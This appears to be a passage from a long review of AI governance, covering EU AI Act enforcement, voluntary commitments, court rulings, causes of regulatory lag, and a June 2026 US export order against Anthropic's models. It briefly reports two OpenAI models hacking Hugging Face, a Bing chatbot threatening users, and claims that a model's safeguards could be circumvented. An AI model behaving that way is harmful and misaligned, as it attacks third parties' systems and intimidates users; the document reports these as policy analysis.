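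European governments have been late with a more basic step, naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act nationally. Each member state had to do this by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. Other countries may have chosen an authority without completing the paperwork, so eight is a minimum. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country for missing the deadline (European Commission, *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*).

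The AI Office handles the largest developers, but national authorities enforce the bans and transparency rules for most other AI systems, so the delay matters more for those duties. The Commission writes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement depends on countries designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources. A person who suspects a small local company of using a banned system may get a different response in Ireland than in a country that has not set up its authority.

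The amending law cites these delays and late technical standards as reasons for changing the Act. The high-risk rules are thus too new to judge, and are also partly a case of governments not making the preparations they had agreed to.

### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also relied on voluntary commitments, such as those the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 on matters including security and outside testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed guide based on eight of these commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures. The average score was about half the maximum, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

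As with Local Law 144, silence is hard to interpret. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The scores measure what companies let the public verify, so a company with a low score may still behave well. But the researchers' main point is that a government can rely little on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

The EU has tried to combine promises with legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta did not. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and, according to Christoph, can expect more requests for information. The August requests let the AI Office compare what signatories promised with what they can document, a power the White House never had over its own list.

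### Older laws that already apply to AI

Governments have more experience with AI than a count of laws with "AI" in the title would suggest, because courts, data protection authorities and sector regulators have dealt with AI for years under general laws. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The maps of governance documents show that most bodies that now handle general-purpose AI in middle-power countries have mandates that predate it.

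Some of these cases went into considerable technical detail. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken the law. It relied on the right to privacy, data protection law and a duty on public bodies to consider equality, none of which mentions AI. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer regarded details of its training data as commercially confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse for failing to check.

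New York's hiring law was weakened because an employer can escape the audit duty by giving the score slightly less weight. Another case, in Europe, dealt with a similar problem. A bank refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how much the score mattered in practice and made the company that produced it answerable.

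Officials drafting AI rules can learn from these judgements how lawyers will contest a vague phrase like "substantially assist". But a court usually acts after someone has been harmed, found out about it and paid for a lawyer, and the Bridges case took about two years. General laws work best where AI does something the law already regulates, such as lending or policing. They help much less with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, because no existing regulator was testing anything similar.

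Governments have some experience of applying newer general laws to AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after its Grok tool was linked to sexually explicit images on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act's ban on such systems started eleven months later. Officials who worked on the Grok case will have some idea of what evidence they need to apply the new ban and how a company is likely to respond.

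### Carried out but never evaluated

A rule may do no good even if everyone obeys it. The 18 employers whose audits the students found had complied with Local Law 144 at least in publishing them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* describes the law as having established procedural compliance while leaving remedies to other mechanisms. Nobody seems to have shown whether applicants to those employers were treated more fairly as a result.

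Researchers could find out whether the law helped by comparing selection rates before and after July 2023 at companies that hire both in New York City and elsewhere. If it did, the gaps between groups should have narrowed more in the city. But the companies hold the data, and the law requires them to publish only a summary about the tool, which may pool results from many employers. A regulator could ask for the rest. Alternatively, researchers could send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, a method economists have used for decades to detect discrimination. This wouldn't need the companies' cooperation, but it would still be difficult to separate the law's effect from other changes in hiring after 2023.

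A journalist or a member of Congress can learn from a federal AI inventory that an agency uses software to screen benefit claims. That is useful, but the inventory does not record how often the software wrongly rejects a claim. Agencies could publish complete inventories for years without anyone learning whether these errors had become rarer.

SB 53 may end up in the same position. Developers can file every report on time, and the state can publish its summaries, without anyone knowing whether serious incidents have become less likely. A rise in reported incidents could come from more dangerous models or from more honest reporting. California has no official count from before 2026 for comparison, because no law required one.

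The EU still has time to avoid this for its high-risk rules. Uuk reports that the AI Office has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to make, and has asked organisations to try it out. Those trials should improve the template, but to learn whether the duties themselves help, somebody would also have to record how hiring and credit systems treat people now, before the rules start to apply in December 2027.

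## Why research and policy lag behind deployment

Hundreds of millions of people were using AI chatbots before the first duties in the EU's AI Act applied. One explanation for such delays is timing, since nobody can study or regulate a product before they know what it does. Other proposed causes are academic careers, companies' control of models and data, industry lobbying, politics, and a shortage of skilled officials. All of these can contribute at once, so evidence that one is present doesn't show how much of the delay it causes. A more useful test is whether research or rules are lacking in the areas where each explanation would lead us to expect gaps.

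### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because people build other things around the technology. A school district that has replaced its tutors with an AI system, for example, can't withdraw the system without hiring tutors again.

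The pacing problem is about speed rather than knowledge. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argues that technology is speeding up while legal oversight is, "if anything, slowing down", because legislatures are gridlocked and agencies take longer to make rules. Some problems then fall under outdated rules and others under none. The chapter appears in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book of essays on technologies such as robotics and nanotechnology.

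Rules can also become outdated because of poor drafting rather than slow legislation. Marchant and colleagues describe a US air-pollution statute in which Congress tied clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard but also told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Updating it would make the requirements absurd, a problem that better drafting would have prevented.

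New AI models come out in less time than laws and studies take. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5, along with a more restricted version called Fable 5, about two months later, on 9 June. The table assumes a slower pace of one new leading model every four months.

| Process | Months | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) | 39 | About 10 |
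| AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models (August 2025) | 51 | About 13 |
| AI Act, from proposal to duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (December 2027) | 79 | About 20 |
| Strauss and colleagues' study of AI research, from the end of its data (March 2025) to journal publication (2026) | At least 9 | At least 2 |

A new model doesn't make every rule or finding obsolete. A study of how often one chatbot flatters its users may be out of date when the next version appears, but a study of how a year of flattery affects teenagers probably won't be. Rules also differ in how long they stay relevant. A rule about one training method may soon be obsolete, while a duty to report serious incidents can apply to any model.

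Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, gives genetically modified crops as a precedent. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before release, without trying to match the pace of biotechnology. Kim thinks AI is harder to govern because governments had little part in building its foundations and can't predict how it will develop. Even developers find out what a larger model can do only after training it.

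The speed of AI development is probably not the main cause of the lag, because governments often struggle with older and more stable uses of AI too. Companies were using software to score loan and job applicants long before ChatGPT, yet the EU has postponed its duties for these uses, and New York City seldom checked whether employers obeyed its hiring law. Companies now build hiring tools on language models, which helps explain why auditors struggle to test them. But a city inspector can check whether an employer has posted a notice without knowing anything about language models.

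Collingridge proposed ways to deal with the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping more than one technical option open, managing how entrenched a technology becomes, and choosing designs that tolerate human error. They complain that scholars of responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, accepts that knowledge and control are often in tension but proposes ways around the problem. It divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can therefore learn about a harm in time and still fail to act because it lacks one of these.

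### Academic incentives

Young academics usually need to publish in the leading journals or conferences of one discipline, where reviewers tend to reward new methods or theories. A two-year study of whether a city enforces its AI law may seem technically dull to computer scientists and too statistical to lawyers, and it may show only that little happened. A paper proposing a new framework for algorithmic accountability is quicker to write and less risky.

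This would lead to a literature with many proposals and few tests, which is roughly what Birkstedt and colleagues found for articles and Kuehnert and colleagues found for practical tools. Publication is also slow enough that the data in Strauss and colleagues' study were at least nine months old when the journal version appeared.

The evidence that disciplines ignore each other is weaker. Khan and colleagues found that academics and practitioners emphasize different things in their work, but this doesn't show that disciplines fail to read each other. A direct test would be to count how often law reviews, computer science conferences and public administration journals cite each other on a single question, such as whether bias audits work.

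Slow review and pressure to publish probably don't fully explain why AI research lags behind deployment, because medical researchers face both and still run thousands of trials. They can do so partly because regulators won't approve a new drug without trials, so companies pay for them. Almost no AI law requires anyone to measure a product's effect on its users before or after release. Academic incentives may matter mainly because no regulator or customer is demanding a different kind of research.

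Researchers can also get around the delays by posting preprints, which already reach US agencies in large numbers, and groups such as GovAI don't depend on journals at all. But GovAI's research team is small, and universities employ far more people who could do this work, who still need tenure from their own departments.

### Access to models, data and computing power

Nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry, according to AI Index figures that Kim cites. Outsiders can query most of these models, but they normally can't see the training data, usage records, or unreleased versions. If access were the main obstacle, researchers would publish many studies of public models' answers and few that need private records. That fits the field's tendency to study models more than their use.

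Computing power gets more attention, partly because the gap between universities and companies is so large. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Princeton and Meta announced purchases of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week. Princeton was buying 300 and Meta 350,000, more than 1,100 times as many. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. These figures are two years old, and they matter most to people who want to train large models. The students who investigated New York's hiring law didn't need a supercomputer, but researchers in technical AI governance more often do, for example to test whether a model's safeguards survive further training.

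Companies attract AI researchers with more computing power and higher pay. Stanford HAI says that new AI PhDs were equally likely to choose universities and companies in 2011, but nearly 70% went to companies by 2020. It also says that US computer science professors earn $113,000 on average, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earn $335,000. The two groups aren't equivalent, since the professors work in every branch of computer science and the scientists work for some of the best-paying employers in the world. The difference is still large enough to influence someone choosing between a career auditing models and one building them.

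Companies and public bodies have started to give academics more access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten such programmes in September 2026, including research credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found three hidden requirements across the ten programmes that only an institution could meet, far fewer than Lavinda had expected. Of the ten, nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anybody had used it or what they had achieved.

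Lavinda then followed what happened after the author's research team was awarded 25 seats on an AI service. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. The author asked whether the team could use the service with public scientific data and received a ticket, but no substantive answer in the next 18 days. This is one request at one university, 18 days isn't very long, and the author was reporting a delay to their own request. But it shows an obstacle that no AI company can remove, the university's own approval process. The company could count the seats as awarded while the students still had no permission to use them.

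Most of these programmes also offer only a limited kind of access. They provide credits, seats or computing time, largely so that scientists can use AI in their own work. A sociologist can use free credits to ask a model 10,000 questions and still not know what teenagers ask it.

Evaluators inside the companies can see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the evaluation group METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

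These arrangements partly address the complaint about access, since outsiders can now examine work that academics outside the company could not see. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that some regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them or end the arrangement. Inviting six people from one organisation does not give the whole field access, and a university team whose questions the company doesn't welcome has no right to the same access.

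Limited access also does not explain why some areas have so little research. Anyone can test a public model on diplomatic tasks, yet Pozniak and Sania found hardly any evaluations for foreign policy. Most of the studies that researchers could have done did not require withheld data.

### Industry influence

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules, or the information behind them, to its own interest, and AI companies have a strong motive to try. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. It also notes that France and Germany successfully pressed for the AI Act to place weaker requirements on foundation models, the large general systems behind many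 AI products.

The lobbying total measures effort rather than success, and it covers all digital policy. In the French and German case, the governments did the visible lobbying. They cited competitiveness, and both had domestic AI companies to protect. Industry may still have influenced them, but ministers who sincerely wanted the jobs would likely have done the same.

Regulatory capture is hard to test because it can seem to explain any result. A researcher can attribute a weak law to the industry blocking a stronger one, or a strict law to the largest companies wanting to burden their smaller rivals. To avoid this, a researcher has to establish what particular companies wanted before the decision and check which of them got it. Comparing drafts from before and after companies submitted their comments would be a good start.

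Companies can also influence research by deciding which results to publish, who receives data and which academics to hire. Judging by public comments, they don't overwhelm US agencies with citations. Supporters of the capture theory can reply that companies also exert influence by preventing things, such as a vote on a bill or a study that needs their data. This is a fair point, and researchers could partly test it by comparing what happens to similar bills in US states with and without large AI employers.

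### Rivalry, elections and crises

International rules face political obstacles that research can't remove. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued that real cooperation is difficult because international institutions are dysfunctional and AI is important to competition between states. They recommended strengthening the weak bodies that already exist instead of creating new ones. The Chatham House paper of March 2026 was more pessimistic. It argued that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would show confidential model weights to outsiders.

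This explains why binding global rules are scarce. It explains less about domestic rules, because Chinese policy doesn't stop Washington from inspecting American models. Governments hold back at home because they fear falling behind. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that many governments were reluctant to slow down in a race that could affect their economies and security for decades.

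Domestic politics can stop a rule even when members of both parties support it. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that Mythos was too dangerous to release, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later, according to Parekh, the bill had stalled, along with dozens of others, and the chairman of the responsible committee didn't expect a vote on AI legislation until the following year.

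A new government can also remove a rule much faster than its predecessor made it. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Trump took only hours to rescind Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results. Officials who had learned to read those results lost the legal basis for receiving them. But elections are only part of the explanation, since the federal inventories of AI use survived two changes of administration, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules without a change of government.

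Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. They compare three earlier crises, including the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board. In 2008, all major economies were losing money at once, officials understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to respond.

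The other two cases were less encouraging. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments disputed where the virus came from and distrusted each other's experts, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

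The Chatham House paper concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting agreement when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people trust technical experts in that area, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. Three cases chosen for their variety can't prove this. But stating the conditions beforehand is useful, because otherwise any crisis that didn't lead to agreement could be dismissed as too small.

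The hacking of Hugging Face by two OpenAI models in July 2026 was a small test of whether an AI incident leads to regulation. Parekh reports that Representative Ted Lieu then filed a bill to require a kill switch for AI models but couldn't get enough support. The incident met few of the four conditions, since it hurt one company, killed nobody and gave China no reason to feel threatened. It is therefore weak evidence of how a disaster would affect regulation, but it shows that supporters of regulation can't count on an alarming headline to get a bill passed.

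Waiting for a disaster can also limit who has a say in the rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little influence. If governments leave AI rules until an emergency, those rules may reflect the preferences of whoever happens to be involved at the time.

### Government capacity

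Regulators compete for staff with the companies they regulate, and few civil service pay scales reach $335,000. According to the Chatham House paper, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, and Britain set aside £100 million over two years for its AI safety institute. By comparison, the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026.

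That comparison is striking but not very informative. A food safety agency needs less money than the food industry because inspecting a kitchen costs less than running one. The budget needed to oversee AI likewise depends on the cost of inspection, which involves reading each developer's documents, repeating a sample of its tests and, occasionally, defending a decision in court. The AI Office has about two enforcement staff for each developer and probably needs more for this work, but not hundreds of times more.

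Organisation can matter as much as money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, doesn't assess AI models itself. According to S&P Global (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that this work is the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. BIS was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, yet it had not added any names to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. That pause may have been a diplomatic choice, which more inspectors wouldn't change.

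New York City provides a clearer test, because state auditors reviewed the same companies as city officials and found far more possible breaches of the city's hiring law. The comparison can't show whether the city's inspectors lacked the skill to find more or their superiors had never asked them to.

### "Law cannot keep up" and the export controls of June 2026

The main dissenting view is that "law cannot keep up" is often an excuse. A legislator who doesn't want to regulate AI can blame the speed of technology and avoid an argument with voters or donors. If this view is right, we would expect governments to act quickly when they want to, and June 2026 offers a test because the US government wanted to act.

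On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Two days after that, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

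Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order, which came three days after the models' release, the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

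Without a new law from Congress, the order relied on two older powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A 2018 statute allows the Commerce Department to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that risk as the reason for the order, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

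The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the order to Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, which is private. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. This order was new in covering every foreigner in the world and in treating answers to a foreigner's questions over the internet as exports. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

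The department loosened its terms quickly too, and the whole episode lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June it let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that it lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and fix security risks proactively.

It also affected OpenAI, which had received no such letter. On 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement had become voluntary in name only. The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but Kessler said something similar when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS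 had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

The dissenters are therefore right that government isn't always slow. June 2026 isn't the only example. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT about four months after its launch. The EU had a ban on sexual deepfakes in force within a year of opening its Grok investigation, helped by an amending law that was already in progress.

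But these cases were easier to act on than many AI problems, because officials already had a legal power or a bill they could use and an identifiable company to deal with. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on servers under its control. If it had published the weights, people would have kept their copies regardless of what Lutnick wrote.

The Commerce Department also saved time by skipping much of what makes lawmaking slow, including publishing a standard and inviting comments. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said no such review was required. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It says it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The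 company had an interest in playing down the problem. The government says it made its own assessment, but outsiders can't check either account.

Some of the lost time would have been useful. With a public standard, other developers would have known what to fix, and a review might have caught the problem with Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the department exempted two weeks later. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would take more than three days the first time, but officials could use it quickly if Congress wrote it before the next emergency. Congress's delay is much harder to blame on technology, because legislators have known since at least April 2026 that they might need such a process.

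### Which shortages the explanations fit

Several cases in this debate help sort the explanations by ruling out at least one. Lack of access can't be the main reason for the shortage of foreign policy evaluations, because researchers can test public models. Academic incentives explain it better, along with the fact that no foreign ministry demands and funds such studies. By contrast, access is probably the largest obstacle to studying how chatbots affect users, since the companies hold the records. Time is another obstacle, because more funding can't shorten a study that follows teenagers for a year.

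Policy practice is underdeveloped for different reasons. Whether a law passes depends largely on politics, and regulators then need the capacity to apply it well. Governments can choose a national authority to enforce the AI Act without understanding the latest model, so the pace of AI development is a poor excuse for missing that deadline, as some EU governments did. Industry pressure may have contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules, but its effect can't be measured from a lobbying total that covers all digital policy.

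More papers and more enforcement wouldn't automatically close the gap between research and practice. Academic incentives lead researchers to publish late and often on questions that officials don't have, while governments publish too little of what they do. The Commerce Department made its most important AI decision of 2026 in a private letter. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August but had still not released the text as of mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). NIST has published no record of what its consortium achieved.

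A scholar who wants to know whether the June order made anyone safer has almost no evidence to study, and an official who faces the same decision in 2029 will have no research to consult. Changes of government make this worse because the people who remember what happened leave. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the government could leave out the method and still publish the standard it applied and the kind of evidence it relied on.

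## Whether rules should wait for better evidence

Governments often have to make decisions about an AI system before anyone has properly studied its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench rules that achieve nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm that a rule could have prevented.

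Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers can't reliably predict from tests how a model will behave in use, and developers keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems to themselves. In one experiment their report describes, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so an official who saw only those scores would have had no reason to act.

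Developers also have to decide whether to act before the evidence is clear. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards are easier to reverse than a law, because a company can loosen an unnecessary filter within days, while a legislature may need years to pass an amendment.

### The case for waiting

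Some people think new AI rules should wait until harm has been demonstrated. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) opposes this view and quotes several people who hold it. One is Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They warn that early rules can fix categories before anyone knows which ones make sense, though they don't oppose regulation. For example, a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although one insurer uses it to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.

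The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk may already be an example, since it is based on the amount of computation used in training. Developers can now also improve a model's results by having it compute more when it answers, which Bengio and colleagues say may make training thresholds less useful.

Early rules may also burden small firms more than large ones, because many compliance costs are fixed. A $500,000 audit would take 10% of revenue at a firm with $5 million in sales, but 0.005% at one with $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, and California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers. Exemptions are harder to justify in rules about particular uses. A start-up's hiring software can discriminate as badly as a large company's, so exempting the start-up would leave the job applicants it screens unprotected.

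Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can justify drastic rules by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters have no such record or precise model for AI catastrophes, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

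But a risk isn't small just because it has no record of causing harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. There were safety warnings before the last launch, though, so the disaster is a better example of people ignoring evidence than of evidence arriving too late.

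### Producing the evidence

In September 2024, while California's governor was considering SB 1047, 17 researchers proposed a way to settle disputes over whether AI rules should wait for better evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), they called for a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy. They proposed four steps: list AI's risks, study how much each adds to existing dangers, list the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. The blueprint might set out what a government should do if a model could break into a power company's network, so that people who disagree about when that will happen could still agree on the response.

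Casper and colleagues found these steps too vague. For example, researchers had already published a large database of AI risks, so it was unclear what would complete the first step. Casper and colleagues also worried that politicians could use a demand for evidence to delay any action. Transformer had reported that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047, and that they sometimes implied governments should ignore catastrophic risks until researchers learned more.

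Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is also skewed because the people who produce it choose what to study and what to publish. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Crude insults in a model's answers are easier to measure than subtle associations between words and ethnic groups. Western researchers who study fairness may overlook discrimination by caste, which matters greatly in India.

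Industry money could add to the skew. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study that found 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding from one. The measure is broad, since it counts one old grant the same as a current salary, and it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because these would produce more evidence. They propose 15 goals and compare seven jurisdictions: Brazil,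 Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

| Proposed goal | Jurisdictions that fully met it in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government institutes that study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea |
| Basic documents on a model's scale and intended uses | EU |
| Developers' own risk assessments | EU, South Korea |
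| Independent risk assessments | None |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU |
| Reports on security measures | EU |
| Reports on computing power | None |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | None |
| Public access to redacted versions of these documents | None |
| Courts' power to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China |
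| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU |
| Incident reports | EU |

The table describes enacted laws rather than how they have been applied. The California and Illinois laws have since narrowed some gaps by covering incident reports and independent audits.

The proposal to let courts compare documents could undermine the others. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in a lawsuit. A legal duty would force companies to write something, but their lawyers would probably edit it heavily if a court might read it. By contrast, the US reporting system for aviation near misses, run by NASA, keeps reporters' names confidential.

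The two groups' positions became closer in 2025. All 17 researchers from the 2024 statement and three others published a paper in *Science* that asked governments to require more disclosure from major developers, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) introduced the paper to a wider audience. Several of the researchers had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That report came out three months before the governor signed SB 53, so it may have influenced the law.

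### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Those industries promoted biased science and told the public that researchers knew too little to justify action. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three statements is about tobacco in 1965, which is about climate change in 1990 and which is about AI in 2024. The statements sound alike, but honest scientists also ask for more evidence when they have little.

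The comparison with tobacco is weakest for extreme risks. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who demanded more proof in 1965 were disputing strong evidence. Evidence for the risks of future AI systems still comes largely from models, laboratory studies and theory, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Some leading figures in AI also warn about its risks, as AI Frontiers points out, whereas tobacco executives did not warn people about cigarettes.

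Casper and colleagues also chose historical cases in which the early warnings proved right. A fair test would include warnings that proved exaggerated. In 1976, for example, the US National Institutes of Health imposed strict safety rules on the recombinant DNA research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as scientists found the work less dangerous than they had feared.

The comparison with tobacco companies works better for products already in wide use, such as hiring software. The companies that sell and use these tools have much of the data on how they treat applicants, and may benefit from keeping it private. That is a good argument for making them disclose it. But to show that these companies are behaving like tobacco companies, critics would need evidence that the companies knew about a harm and denied it, which is much more than Microsoft's silence about Bing shows.

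### Where the positions part

People who disagree about waiting for better evidence often have different rules in mind, and some rules cost far more than others if they prove unnecessary. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a strict licensing rule would certainly prevent it but would keep $20 billion worth of useful products off the market. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 2% ($20 billion ÷ $1 trillion).

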